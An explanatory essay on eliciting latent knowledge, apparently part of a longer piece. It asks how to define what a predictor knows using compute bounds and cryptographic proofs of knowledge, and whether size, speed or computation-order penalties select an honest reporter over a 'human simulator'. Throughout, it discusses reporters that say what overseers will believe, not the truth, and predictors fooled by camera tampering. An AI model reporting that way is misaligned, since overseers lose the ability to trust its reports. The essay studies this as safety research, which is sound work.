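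This form already exists in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. According to the lecture notes *Lecture 9. Resource bounded KC*, Kolmogorov first observed that one could limit the resources such a program uses. The notes define C^(t,s)(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y, using at most time t and memory s. To apply this to the vault, let y be the traces from many nights, x the list of correct answers, and t and s the time and memory that the predictor used. One can then ask whether the shortest program is also no longer than the predictor. The list has to cover many nights because the answer for a single night is one bit, which a trivial program can output.

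### How cryptographers define knowing a secret

Cryptographers also define knowledge by extraction. Suppose Alice wants to log in to a computer by proving that she knows a secret, without revealing it. The computer needs some assurance that anyone who passes the test knows the secret. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) build on earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff to define this knowledge. Alice is the prover and the computer is the verifier. The prover knows the secret if an efficient program that can question the prover, called a knowledge extractor, can output the secret. Bellare and Goldreich explain that the prover "can be modified" to output the secret, which is much like Demski's computationally close version of a person.

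One of their examples uses two networks of points and lines, G1 and G2, that are identical except for the labels on their points. The secret is how to match the points of one to the points of the other. Each round of the test has three steps:

1. The prover shuffles the labels of G1 and sends the resulting network, H.
2. The verifier picks G1 or G2 at random and asks how to match it to H.
3. The prover answers, and the verifier checks the match.

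A prover who knows the secret can always answer. Without the secret, a prover can guess which network the verifier will pick and send a shuffled copy of that one, which works half the time.

Unlike the verifier, the extractor can let the prover send H and answer one question, then return to the moment when the prover sent H and ask the other question instead. One answer matches H to G1 and the other matches H to G2. Combining them gives the match between G1 and G2, which is the secret.

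The extractor must succeed within an average number of steps that is no greater than

|x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)).

Here x is the public input (the pair of networks in the example), |x| is its length, and c is a constant. The probability that the prover convinces the verifier is p(x). The knowledge error κ(x), which is 1/2 in the example, is roughly the probability that the verifier accepts a prover that does not know the secret. If a prover always convinces the verifier, the extractor may take 2|x|^c steps on average. If a prover succeeds 51% of the time, the extractor may take 100|x|^c, because the evidence that this prover knows anything is weaker. If a prover succeeds half of the time or less, the definition requires nothing of the extractor. Repeating the round 20 times and accepting only a prover that passes every time reduces the knowledge error to about one in a million.

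This definition rules out storing the answer in the extractor. The same extractor has to work for every prover and every public input, so nobody can write the secret into it in advance, as one could write the answer for night 731,204 into a program. If the puzzle is easy, the extractor can still compute the secret on its own, and any prover that passes the test then counts as knowing it. Cryptographers avoid this by using puzzles they believe are hard, but the owner of a vault cannot choose which facts about a burglary are hard to infer. The owner also has no way to check the reporter's answers on the nights when the footage fools people, whereas a match between two networks is quick to check.

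Another difference is what the decoder may see. The extractor gets the public input and the prover's replies, but not the prover's private information or random choices. Bellare and Goldreich argue that the definition should capture the knowledge a prover demonstrates in the conversation, which may be less than all it has. A reporter, by contrast, has to read the predictor's internal values because the predictor's output shows nothing about the theft.

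The time limit does not match the extractor's computation to the prover's either, because it depends on the length of the puzzle and how often the prover succeeds, not on how long the prover takes. Each reply counts as only one step for the extractor, however long the prover took to compute it. Bellare and Goldreich put no limit on the prover's computing power, and they reject the view that it makes no sense to talk about what an unlimited machine knows. Under their definition, such a machine may know facts that nobody could deduce in a practical amount of time.

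Later cryptographic work comes closer to requiring that the decoder compute no more than the model. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had measured the knowledge a party gains from a conversation against everything the party could compute in polynomial time. Pass (2006), an MIT thesis, replaces this with the computation the party actually performed, which may be far less. The stricter notion remains valid even if P = NP.

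*Precise Concurrent Zero Knowledge*, by Pandey, Pass and colleagues, applies a similar standard to protocols meant to teach the verifier nothing beyond the truth of the claim. To show that a protocol has this property, cryptographers simulate everything the verifier sees without using the prover's secret. A protocol is "precise" if the simulation takes about as long as the verifier actually spent. Some earlier methods for handling many conversations at once could take the square of that time in the worst case. Both running times count as polynomial, but if the verifier performs 2^34 operations, squaring gives 2^68, about 17 billion times as many.

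### What a definition has to fix

These examples suggest a general template. A predictor knows the answer to a question if there is a reporter that meets the following conditions:

- It uses no more of each stated resource than the predictor does.
- It answers on at least a stated share of inputs from a stated distribution.
- When it answers, it is wrong at most a stated share of the time.
- It reads only the stated parts of the trace.
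- If the definition also limits search cost, someone can find or train the reporter within that limit.

Each resource needs a specified unit. "Run time" could mean the number of operations or clock time. A chip performs many operations at once, so a reporter whose steps must run in sequence can take much longer than the predictor to perform the same number of operations. In sample code, Christiano and colleagues time the reporter with a clock, but they say that in practice one would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and input. The 2^34 operations in the example above are for a single token, and a trace of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand times as many. The sample code measures size by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. A limit on this sum does not limit the number of bits, because a network with billions of parameters can have a small sum if most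 of them are close to zero.

A time limit can apply to every run or only to the average. Bellare and Goldreich limit the average over random choices, while Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, gives a stricter definition in which every run must finish in polynomial time. One could also average a reporter's running time over nights. A reporter that takes a billion steps on one night in a million, and almost none on the others, averages about a thousand steps. If the slow night is the night of the theft, the average is a poor measure of how many steps it takes to detect a theft.

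The distribution of inputs matters because a reporter has to answer for many cases rather than produce a single string. *Proving Computational Ability* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) extends the idea of knowing a secret to being able to compute a function on a given distribution of cases, which is closer to a reporter's task. The frequency of each kind of case also matters. If someone tampers with the camera on one night in a thousand, a reporter that always answers "no tampering" is right 99.9% of the time without reading the trace. One can address this by including more nights with tampering, or by setting separate error tolerances for nights with and without it. The distribution should also include nights that played no part in building the reporter, because a reporter the size of the 10-billion-parameter model has room to store a yes-or-no answer for each of 160 billion nights.

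The error tolerance should account for how well guessing can do, as the knowledge error does in cryptography. If half the nights involve tampering, a reporter that is right 50% of the time is no evidence that the predictor knows anything about the tampering. L-knowledge tolerates no errors but lets a program abstain on every night except one. A practical definition would probably tolerate some errors and allow fewer abstentions.

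How much the reporter has to compute depends on what it can access. Someone who has the sum of the prime numbers below 99,000 can find the sum of those below 100,000 with little more work, but starting from nothing takes much longer. Similarly, a reporter that reads a late layer may find a conclusion that one reading an early layer would have to compute. If the reporter can also see the input, it can use its allowed computation to repeat the predictor's work. And if it can run the predictor again on altered inputs, as an extractor queries a prover, the definition has to specify whether each run counts as one step or as all the operations the predictor performs.

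Finally, the definition may limit only the computation needed to run a reporter, or also the computation needed to find it. A reporter 1,000 bits long might run in an instant, but trying every program of that length would take 2^1000 attempts. Demski acknowledges that a translation may be easy to run but intractable to find. Christiano and colleagues limit both kinds of computation by requiring that training the modified model take a similar amount of computation to training the original.

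Demski hoped to limit search cost through the definition of knowledge. At Level 1, the least demanding of his three versions, a predictor has to know that it knows. He imagines someone who believes water is made of tiny demons but makes the same predictions as a chemist. A slightly different version of this person would answer questions like a chemist, so at Level 2 the person arguably knows the chemistry without being aware of it. Demski argues that deceiving someone requires being aware that one could tell the truth, so a method that worked only at Level 1 might still prevent deception. He thought this awareness might also make the honest reporter easier to find, but had no idea how to formalise it.

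## Is the model's own cost the right limit?

Cost parity sets the reporter's limit, L, to the number of steps the predictor takes, so nobody has to pick a value for L, and the limit rises automatically as predictors grow. One could still ask why the reporter should get exactly that many steps, and not half or ten times as many. A partial answer is that the predictor takes at least one step to read or compute each value in its execution trace, so the trace never has more values than the predictor took steps. A reporter with the same number of steps can therefore always read the whole trace once, while one with far fewer might not be able to.

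A predictor may take longer on some inputs than on others, so the limit has to specify which running time it uses. Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, shows why the worst case is a bad choice. He imagines someone who takes n^50 steps in one conversation out of a hundred and n steps in the rest. If n is 10, a limit set by the worst case allows 10^50 steps for every conversation, although this person nearly always takes ten. Pass instead uses the time taken in the particular conversation, multiplied by a constant such as two, which someone still has to choose. By the same reasoning, if a vault's predictor computes for longer on busy nights, its reporter should not get a busy night's computing time on a quiet night.

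Another argument for parity is that it keeps the safeguard's compute low enough for people to use it. Christiano and colleagues worry that people may have strong incentives to deploy powerful planners whether or not anyone can question them, so a safeguard that needs a lot of compute might go unused. Suppose the vault's owner has enough compute to run the predictor on a million plans. If the owner also runs a reporter on each plan, and the reporter uses as much compute as the predictor, the owner can consider half a million plans. If the reporter uses a hundred times as much, the owner can consider only about 9,900. But the owner could also run the reporter on the winning plan alone, and then even the larger reporter would add just 0.01% to the total compute. The compute the owner can spend on each reporter run therefore depends on how often the reporter runs, and has no obvious connection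 with what the predictor knows.

Demski's argument does concern knowledge. He suggests that people know something if a computationally close version of them could report it, and that knowledge has to be something one could feasibly use. It seems fair to call a vault with a reporter a close version of the original vault if the reporter uses as much compute as the vault, because the combined system needs at most about twice the original's compute and could act on whatever the reporter finds. But two systems can use the same amount of compute and have almost nothing else in common.

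### A strong program attached to a weak one

Suppose two chess programs use the same amount of memory and each perform a billion operations per move, but the weak one judges positions badly and often misses forced checkmates, while the strong one almost never does. The weak program is the predictor, and the question is whether White can force checkmate within six moves. The weak program's trace includes the board position, because that is its input. The strong program can therefore act as the reporter by reading the position, ignoring the rest of the trace, and doing its own analysis. Its answers are nearly always right, and it uses no more memory or computation than the weak program, so under cost parity the weak program counts as knowing about checkmates that it goes on to miss.

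A program that performed a billion pointless operations and then moved at random would get the same credit. Under this definition, padding would even increase what a program knows. If someone makes the weak program count to a billion before each move, it plays exactly as before, but its reporter may use another billion operations and can find deeper checkmates. Rewriting the program to play the same moves in a tenth of the time would reduce what it knows, because its reporter could then use fewer operations.

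This problem remains even if the predictor is so well trained that no program using the same compute would forecast footage much better. Even the best such predictor has to use most of its compute on shadows, reflections and the texture of the pedestal, while a reporter with the same amount can use all of it to work out whether anyone has taken the diamond.

Recomputation is also possible for facts that the predictor really does work out. Suppose the predictor arrives at a fact after c steps and it takes t more steps to translate the fact into human terms. A reporter that sees only the input can run a copy of the predictor for c steps and then translate, at a total cost of

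c + t.

Recomputing the fact from the input and then translating it stays within the limit unless the predictor reaches the fact so late that too few steps remain for the translation. So for most facts, if a reporter succeeds with no more computation than the predictor uses, that is no evidence that it needed any of the trace beyond the input. Christiano and colleagues noticed a similar problem in one of their schemes, which penalizes a reporter for the computation behind each value it reads. If the reporter's own computation were not penalized too, it would do best to read only the earliest values and recompute the rest, so they penalize both.

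Decoders of this kind already exist. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two techniques in which a second language model is given activations from a target model and answers questions about them. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the second model without training it further. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about all the activations in a layer. In most of the tests, both models were copies of Llama with about 8 billion parameters, so the decoder was the same size as the target.

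Li and colleagues taught the decoder about made-up people with made-up countries, foods and games, then gave it activations from a target that had never encountered any of them. A decoder that reported only what the target knew would have scored zero. Patchscopes answered correctly in 24% to 50% of cases, depending on the question, and LIT in 12% to 45%. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but even a guess had to come from a list of invented answers that only the decoder had learned. The decoder got only a name from the target and supplied the facts itself, just as the strong chess program supplied the analysis.

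### Smaller budgets, hidden inputs and comparisons

An obvious repair is to give the reporter only a small fraction of the predictor's budget, say 1%. This does rule out a reporter that repeats most of the predictor's work. But facts differ in how hard they are to read and in how hard they are to work out from nothing. The following numbers are invented, for a predictor that performs 10^12 operations a night:

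| Fact | Operations to read it from the trace | Operations to work it out from the input |
|---|---|---|
| The vault door is open | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| The robber is holding the diamond | 10^9 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 3 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 |

Under parity, the reporter can use as much compute as the predictor, which is enough to work out all three facts from the input. With a limit of 1% of that, or 10^10 operations, it can get the robber's fact only by reading it from the predictor, which is what we wanted. But it can still work out for itself that the door is open, and it can no longer report the tampering. For each fact, the limit should lie between the two numbers in its row, and no single fraction does so for all three rows. A fractional limit also brings back an arbitrary constant, which parity was attractive for avoiding. And if the predictor is bad enough,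 a strong program that uses 1% of the predictor's compute may still outplay it.

Another repair is to hide the raw input from the reporter and give it only the later activations, but a predictor usually needs its input until late in the computation. A chess program, for example, has to track where the pieces are throughout its analysis, so one can recover the position from almost any part of its trace.

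Li and colleagues tested how well this works on Llama by training another copy of it on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from the activations of one middle layer. They then gave the reconstructed text, without the activations, to an ordinary copy of the model and asked it six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. It answered about 64% correctly on average, the same as LIT did with the activations. It did better than LIT on four kinds of question and worse on the two about athletes. Both copies were as large as the target, so together they would violate cost parity in size. The result shows that the activations contain enough of the text to answer many of the questions, but it doesn't show that a single decoder of the target's size reconstructs the text internally and answers from it.

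One can hide more of the trace from the decoder. When Li and colleagues reconstructed the text from a single activation, the copy was less accurate, and on three of the six kinds of question, answers from it were significantly worse than those from Patchscopes. Patchscopes had an easier test, though, because it produced many outputs and only one had to contain the answer. So a narrow enough view of the trace makes it harder to start again from the input. It also makes it harder to read facts that the predictor spreads over many activations, and the owner may not know in advance where those facts are.

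A more promising repair is the comparison suggested by Aaronson's waterfall, which credits the predictor only with what the reporter gains over a decoder that sees the input alone. This handles the chess example, because the strong program does equally well given only the board. If we apply Pass's standard to reporters, the trace contributes nothing to an answer that the reporter could have reached from the input in about the same time. This test uses the reporter's own computation as the standard, so we no longer need the predictor's.

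Pass's standard is useful for what he calls "semi-easy" properties, and most facts about a burglary are probably of this kind. In his example, a researcher takes n^5 steps to find a correlation in a public database and wants to prove that it exists without making other correlations any easier to find. Counting actual steps matters here because a standard that treats everything computable in polynomial time as already available would leave nothing to protect.

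The comparison has problems too, as Li and colleagues' results show. On the same six kinds of question, LIT averaged 64% with Llama's activations, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. With Ministral, another model of about the same size, LIT scored 61% and the text-only copy 68%. Neither decoder gained anything from the activations. This doesn't show that the targets didn't know the answers, since each text-only decoder is a copy of its target and got most of them right. A gain of zero means only that we can't learn anything about the target in particular from the decoder's answers. This is the same difficulty as with the dark vault, except that here the fact is easy because the decoder has already learned it, not because it takes little computation.

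A positive gain can mislead too. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a target on biographies of invented people whose attributes fit the associations of their names. LIT then named a person's country in 72% of cases, compared with 36% for a model given only the text. But LIT was apparently guessing from the names. When they trained another target on the same people with the attributes shuffled, so that names gave no clue, it scored 3%. Li and colleagues suggest that LIT beat the text-only model because its training had taught it to answer briefly, while the other model tended to ramble and only the first 20 tokens counted towards the score. For a fair comparison, the two decoders should have the same size and training and differ only in their input.

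### When translation costs more than prediction

Parity can also be too strict. Christiano and colleagues consider how to extract the number of people in a room from a predictor's internal representation. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the translation may be simple. It gets harder if the representation uses molecules, and harder still with atoms and then fields. They see no obvious upper bound on the translation's complexity, although they admit that this series must end because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about cases where the predictor's internal concepts are not tidy abstractions of any kind.

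The number of operations a reporter needs depends on the question as well as on the concepts. Suppose the predictor records what occupies each of a million points in the vault, using 100 operations per point, or 10^8 in total. To find the diamond, a reporter can check every point once, which takes 10^6 operations, or 1% of the predictor's total. But if a question involves every pair of points, there are about 5 × 10^11 pairs to compare. Unless there is a shortcut, which isn't guaranteed, the reporter needs at least 5,000 times as many operations as the predictor.

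Even two similar models can be hard to translate between. When Li and colleagues used LIT to train Ministral to read Llama's activations, Ministral answered 0% of the questions about currencies correctly, compared with 79% when Llama read its own. On the other five kinds of question, Ministral got at most 20% right. Both are language models of about the same size trained on human text, so their concepts are presumably not very different. This training method did not find a translator that takes little compute, but one may still exist.

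Christiano offered a reason for hope in his reply to Demski. If knowledge means what the predictor actually uses to lower its loss, then perhaps the reporter need cost no more than the part of the predictor that does this work, plus a term that depends only on the human's model of the world. Write P* for that part of the predictor and h for the human term. The hoped-for bound is

cost(R) ≤ cost(P*) + h.

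The case of the tampered camera shows why this is plausible. If the predictor uses the tampering to make its forecast, some later part of its computation has to respond to it, however tangled the representation is. That part takes no more computation than the whole predictor, and a reporter could copy it. The reporter then has to connect the result with what people mean by "tampering", which depends on people. But the predictor may never separate the tampering from everything else. It could carry a tangled mixture of facts all the way to the pixels, leaving no convenient intermediate result to copy. Christiano claimed only that there was "some hope" of such a bound.

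If the bound holds, it supports a limit slightly looser than parity. A human term of 10^9 operations adds a negligible 0.1% for a predictor that performs 10^12, but it is ten times the total for a predictor that performs 10^8. The bound also makes the 1% limit look worse, since a reporter may need as much computation as P*.

A later reply on the same forum objects that Christiano's argument covers only facts that the predictor represents explicitly. The predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without representing that the diamond is in the vault. We'd like to say that the predictor knows this too, but the reporter has to do a further calculation to get there. There are arbitrarily many such calculations, and they can be arbitrarily complex. Restricting the reporter to exactly what the predictor represents could make it useless, but without this restriction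 there is no limit on how much computation it could need.

If the vault is a box, checking whether the diamond is inside takes only six further comparisons, two for each dimension, which parity easily allows. Other questions about the same facts are much harder, such as whether any sequence of moves would let an accomplice reach the diamond before dawn. So the objection doesn't show that parity is too strict for the questions an owner most wants to ask, but it does show that Christiano's bound can't justify parity as a general definition, because the bound doesn't specify how much further calculation should count as part of knowing.

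Ordinary usage gives little guidance here either. According to the same forum reply, there is no clear line between calculations that take people a little while, such as 26 × 37, and those they could never finish, such as factoring a cryptographic-size number. Where the line falls also depends on who is calculating. Parity sets the limit at the amount of computation the predictor itself uses. This is convenient, but nobody has shown that knowledge stops there. The reply suggests settling for a reporter that can answer a finite list of questions rather than every possible one. For a vault, "is the diamond inside?" and a few follow-up questions may be enough, and one can then check whether parity is adequate for those questions.

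### Which mistake does more harm

A definition can credit a predictor with too much knowledge or too little. Demski accepts the first mistake because extra answers do no harm. But if the definition leaves out something the predictor knows, a reporter can satisfy the definition and still fail to mention the theft. When the goal is to extract facts, this is a good argument for a generous limit, and the recomputation objection is much weaker. An owner who learns from the strong chess program that checkmate is coming has no reason to mind that the weak program missed it.

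The argument assumes that the extra answers are true. The definition of L-knowledge guarantees this, because a program counts only if it is right whenever it answers, but nobody can check a real reporter on the nights that matter. A reporter that works things out for itself might be right on every night that people can label, then fail on the night of an attack that the predictor understands and the reporter doesn't. Li and colleagues saw something similar with the shuffled biographies, where the decoders' answers agreed better with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones the target had learned. If the shuffled attributes had been true, the decoders would have misled the owner even though the target was right. So the source of an answer matters even to an owner who only wants the truth.

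Demski's argument fails more clearly when the aim is to judge what a system did knowingly. Suppose thieves fool the vault's predictor, so it misses the theft and forecasts an undisturbed pedestal. Investigators later build a detector of equal cost that spots the theft in the early footage. Under cost parity, the predictor would count as having known about the theft. The owner would wrongly conclude that it had withheld the truth, and would try to make it more honest instead of better at noticing thefts.

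Parity here measures something closer to negligence than to knowledge. It tests whether a system with the same resources could have foreseen the harm, much as a court may ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have known. That may be a sensible standard for the company that built the vault. It would also fit what Demski calls malign negligence, if the comparison were with a close version of the same system rather than with any program using the same resources. But a standard that forbids knowingly causing a catastrophe is supposed to identify the systems that foresaw one and went ahead, and a definition that also includes merely incompetent systems doesn't do that.

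Crediting a predictor with too much knowledge also distorts research. Christiano remarks that arguments that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible very often involve cases where it isn't clear that the model knows the fact in question. With a generous enough definition of knowledge, one can "refute" any method by pointing to a fact the method failed to extract, even though the model never worked that fact out.

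When we are judging a model, underestimating what it knows is no safer than overestimating it. In the table above, decoding the tampering takes 30% as much computation as the predictor uses, so under the 1% limit the predictor didn't know about the tampering, even if its forecast depended on it. A system could then be cleared of knowing something it used, only because its representation took too much computation to decode.

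An owner can therefore set the limit differently for the two purposes. To extract facts, the owner can reasonably give the reporter as much computation as the budget allows, even if that matches or exceeds what the predictor uses. To establish that the predictor knew something, the investigators should get a correct answer within the limit and also show that an equally large and equally well-trained decoder needs far more computation, or gets far more answers wrong, when it sees only the input. With the invented numbers above, the case that the predictor knew is strong for the robber holding the diamond, where the trace cuts the computation needed by a factor of 500, and for the open door, where it cuts it by a factor of 100. The case is much weaker for the tampering, where the trace saves less than two thirds of the computation. For a fact that is obvious from the pixels, such as the darkness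 of the vault, the trace may save nothing, and the case would have to rest on other evidence, such as whether the forecast changes when someone alters the activations that represent the darkness.

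## Do penalties on size and run time select the honest reporter?

A compute limit determines which reporters are allowed, but the vault's owner also needs a training method that produces the direct translator and not the human simulator. Both can use far less compute than the predictor, and their answers don't distinguish them in training. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a structural difference that training could penalize, starting with size and run time.

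The penalty enters the quantity that training tries to minimize:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty.

The answer loss measures how badly the reporter's answers fit the human labels. The penalty might be the sum of the reporter's squared parameters, or the time the reporter takes to answer. The developers choose the weight λ, which is 0.1 in the sample code.

Suppose both reporters fit the labels perfectly, and the translator has a penalty of 3 and the simulator a penalty of 5. With the penalty's weight λ at 0.1, their total losses are 0.3 and 0.5. The translator's total is lower for any positive λ, so training selects the translator if it finds the reporter with the lowest total.

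The weight λ matters once some labels are wrong. If people mislabel one case in a thousand and each mistake adds 1 to the loss on that case, the translator's total rises to 0.301. The simulator reproduces the mistakes, so its total stays at 0.5. The translator's total would stay lower as long as fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong. A larger λ would tolerate more errors, but if λ were too large, training would select a reporter that always answers "yes", because such a reporter is very small and fast. Christiano and colleagues argue that any penalty that favors the translator when the labels are perfect will also tolerate a small number of errors, so they first look for a penalty that works with perfect labels.

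### Small reporters

A size penalty seems to favor the translator. The simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, a method of reasoning with it, and a way to extract the footage from the trace. The translator only has to specify which of the predictor's values correspond to the concepts in a question. To answer questions about the diamond, the translator has to locate diamonds and pedestals. The simulator also has to model shadows, screens and robbers, because these can affect what a person concludes from the footage.

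Christiano and colleagues suggest increasing this advantage by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. One trustworthy narrow reporter could help with other questions too, because developers could train a general reporter to agree with it.

But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the human model takes 10^9 bits and the translator is 0.1% of the predictor's size. If the predictor has 10^10 bits, the translator has 10^7 and is a hundred times smaller than the simulator. If the predictor has 10^15 bits, the translator has 10^12 and is a thousand times larger than the simulator. Cost parity allows both reporters in both cases, so the size penalty selects the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second.

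The simulator may not need its own human model, because a predictor that forecasts footage of people already has to model them, and the simulator could reuse that part. Christiano and colleagues don't focus on this possibility because preventing the reuse would not solve the problem. The simulator could still include its own human model, which would be smaller than a translation if the predictor were large enough.

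The translator could be smaller if it identified concepts by a few facts about them. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, the reporter could specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, then search for the arrangement of quarks that fits. This might take far fewer bits than describing the arrangement directly. But it is difficult to restrict the search so that it can't return the human simulator, which also fits everything people believe about diamonds.

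### Fast reporters

To answer even a simple question, the simulator has to work through the human model, while the translator can look up a conclusion the predictor has already computed. This gives the translator an advantage that may persist as predictors grow, although lookups also take longer in a larger predictor. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, even a little work on each one adds up to a lot of computation.

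As a made-up example, suppose the translator takes 10^9 steps to read an answer, and the simulator has to consider every combination of k uncertain yes-or-no facts, which takes 2^k steps. With 20 uncertain facts, the simulator needs about 10^6 steps and is a thousand times faster than the translator. With 40, it needs about 10^12 steps and is a thousand times slower. The predictor may also have had to deal with many combinations, but the penalty on the reporter does not include that work.

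The result therefore depends on how hard the training questions are for the simulator. Inferences that are too hard even for the predictor, such as deciphering the thieves' message, don't help because the translator then has nothing to read. The owner needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage, that the predictor has worked out, and whose answers the labelers know for some other reason.

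Christiano and colleagues want data with questions that are hard for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what happened. They have no good recipe for producing such data. The trusted operator who exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software could supply such questions, but a simulator of someone watching would need at most a hundred attempts to find a single weakness. If the operator combined five, the simulator would have to search about 75 million combinations, unless it could find the five one at a time. Translation also has to save more time than any other change to the simulator, such as checking the most common weaknesses first.

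A run-time penalty can also select a reporter that neither translates nor simulates. Without a size penalty, the fastest reporter may be a table of the training questions and their answers. It can find one of 10,000 entries with 14 yes-or-no comparisons, because 2^14 is 16,384, but it can't answer a question about a new night. A size penalty would exclude the table, but it would also count against a large translator. The developers then have to decide how many bits of size are worth one step of run time, and that rate determines whether a translator that is larger but faster than the simulator gets a lower total penalty.

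Counting the logic gates in a circuit that computes the answers would combine size and time without a separate rate. A later essay on speed penalties considers this the most promising version but gives no reason to think it strikes the right balance. The essay also warns that a fast program may omit work it never needed in training. In its example, a model learns to predict how spheres bounce in a box. If only nearby spheres collide during training, the model can save time by checking only neighboring pairs, but its predictions fail once the spheres mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem.

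### Counting cells in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make the comparison of computing requirements more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

The people in this example can see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the counts in terms of objects. One kind of object, which they call D, adds 5 to the count and moves diagonally. The predictor uses the rules for cells. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid and discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far.

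Now someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain location and time. The translator stores the pattern of cells that makes up a D, looks for it at that location in each remaining history, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The simulator extracts only the counts from each history, reasons from them with the human rules about objects, and reports the probability that a person would give.

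The translator has to store and check every cell in the pattern, so its size and run time grow in proportion to the number of cells, n. The simulator's size grows more slowly, since a rule such as "moves diagonally" doesn't get longer when the object has more cells. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's run time grows more slowly too, but they have to assume that people who live among larger objects also observe the world more coarsely.

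To see where the order changes, suppose that the translator costs n and the simulator costs 10,000 + 10√n. These formulas are invented, but they have the right growth rates:

| Cells in the object, n | Translator's cost | Simulator's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10,022 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 11,051 | 11,051 | 11,051 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

The two costs are equal when n = 10,000 + 10√n. This gives √n = 5 + √10,025, or about 105.1, so the crossover is at about 11,051 cells. The penalty selects the translator for objects smaller than this and the simulator for larger ones. If the human model's fixed cost were a hundred times larger, the crossover would only move to about 1,010,000 cells.

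The honest reporter need not be this large or slow. A large pattern made of repeated parts has a short description, and if only a few kinds of object exist, checking a sample of cells might be enough to tell them apart. The example shows that a penalty on size or time can select the wrong reporter, which is enough for a worst-case argument, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. Christiano and colleagues expect that a messy, realistic predictor might reach the crossover later than a tidy one, because many of its parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

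### When AI helps the human

A commenter on the report objected that the compute the simulator needs should grow too. In the more ambitious schemes, AI assistants help people label the training cases, so a simulator has to reproduce the conclusions people reach with that help. Developers who use more compute for the predictor can also use more for the assistants.

One of the report's authors agreed that this applied to both size and time, but thought time was more promising. Developers might be able to keep making questions that take longer to answer, while there may be a limit to how complex the best human understanding of the world can become. The assistants would also probably share their parameters with the predictor, because training many separate ones would be expensive. A simulator could then reuse those parameters without becoming much larger. Run time is easier to increase because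 the developers need relatively few high-quality labels, so they can use many times the predictor's compute on each one.

How much this helps depends on how fast the simulator's penalty grows. In the Game of Life example, if simulating the assistants adds n/2 to that penalty, the crossover moves from about 11,000 cells to about 23,000, but the simulator still has the lower penalty above that size. If it adds 2n, the translator has the lower penalty at every size.

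To rely on this, the developers would have to know that no simulator can reach the same conclusions with less computation than the people and assistants used, and nobody knows how to establish that. And if people with assistants can already work out more than the translator reports, why would the owner need a reporter? One answer is that their help might be practical for a few thousand training cases but not for every plan the vault evaluates.

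### Charging for values the predictor computes late

Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes its values. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, and a reporter that depends on the footage is suspect, because a translator should be able to read the diamond's location from earlier values. Christiano and colleagues therefore penalize the reporter for the computation that produced the values it reads, as well as for its own. In their sample code, the reporter gets only the predictor's inputs and the random numbers used in the forecast. It has to recompute any other value it needs, which adds to its run time.

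Suppose the predictor works through an hour at the vault minute by minute. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera at minute 10 and takes the diamond at minute 12, and the screen rips at minute 50. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor reaches minute 12. The simulator must continue to minute 50 to determine whether people will notice the theft, so it needs over four times as much computation.

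The counterexample is a robber who tampers first, altering the camera at minute 10 so that it will always show the diamond. The robber takes the diamond at minute 40, but only if nobody will be able to tell. The order is now reversed, because what people will believe becomes clear 30 minutes before what happens to the diamond. A reporter can save those 30 minutes of computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it will.

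A reporter may be able to predict what people will believe before it can work out the truth. People form their beliefs from the footage, but the reporter doesn't have to compute the footage if it can already tell what they will conclude from it. Training would favor this shortcut if it ever saved time on a labeled case without causing a wrong answer. For example, a harmless fault might freeze the camera's image early in a night when the diamond stays on its pedestal. On that night, the shortcut gives the correct answer sooner than an honest reporter would.

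The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new proposals and received 197, several of which restricted what the reporter could read. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) group them by how they fail:

- If the reporter pays for each activation it reads and can choose which to read, a few may be enough to determine what people will believe, while the truth takes more.
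- If the reporter must always read the same few activations for a given question, the translator may not find the answer there. A predictor might keep a list of claims about the world and store each one wherever there is room.
- If each reporter in a large group gets a random selection of activations, the hope is that some selections allow translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations, because nearly every selection that allows translation may then allow simulation too.

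A more elaborate proposal trains another model to compress the predictor's state so that the reporter can still answer questions but can't work out what people would see. The best compression might use a human simulator, since it could then discard everything that people don't understand. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for this idea because this counterexample is less certain. The most direct way to find the best compression requires listing every possible world, and it isn't clear that a way that takes less computation always exists.

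### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for the diamond by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, which would give meaningless answers with a predictor that stores other things there. The human simulator works with any predictor whose footage it can read. This suggests penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues do this by basing the penalty on how small a predictor could be and still work with the reporter.

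Let |R| be the size of the reporter, |P| the size of the actual predictor, and m(R) the size of the smallest predictor with which the reporter's answers still look plausible to people. Apart from a term for how plausible the answers are, the penalty is

|R| + |P| − m(R).

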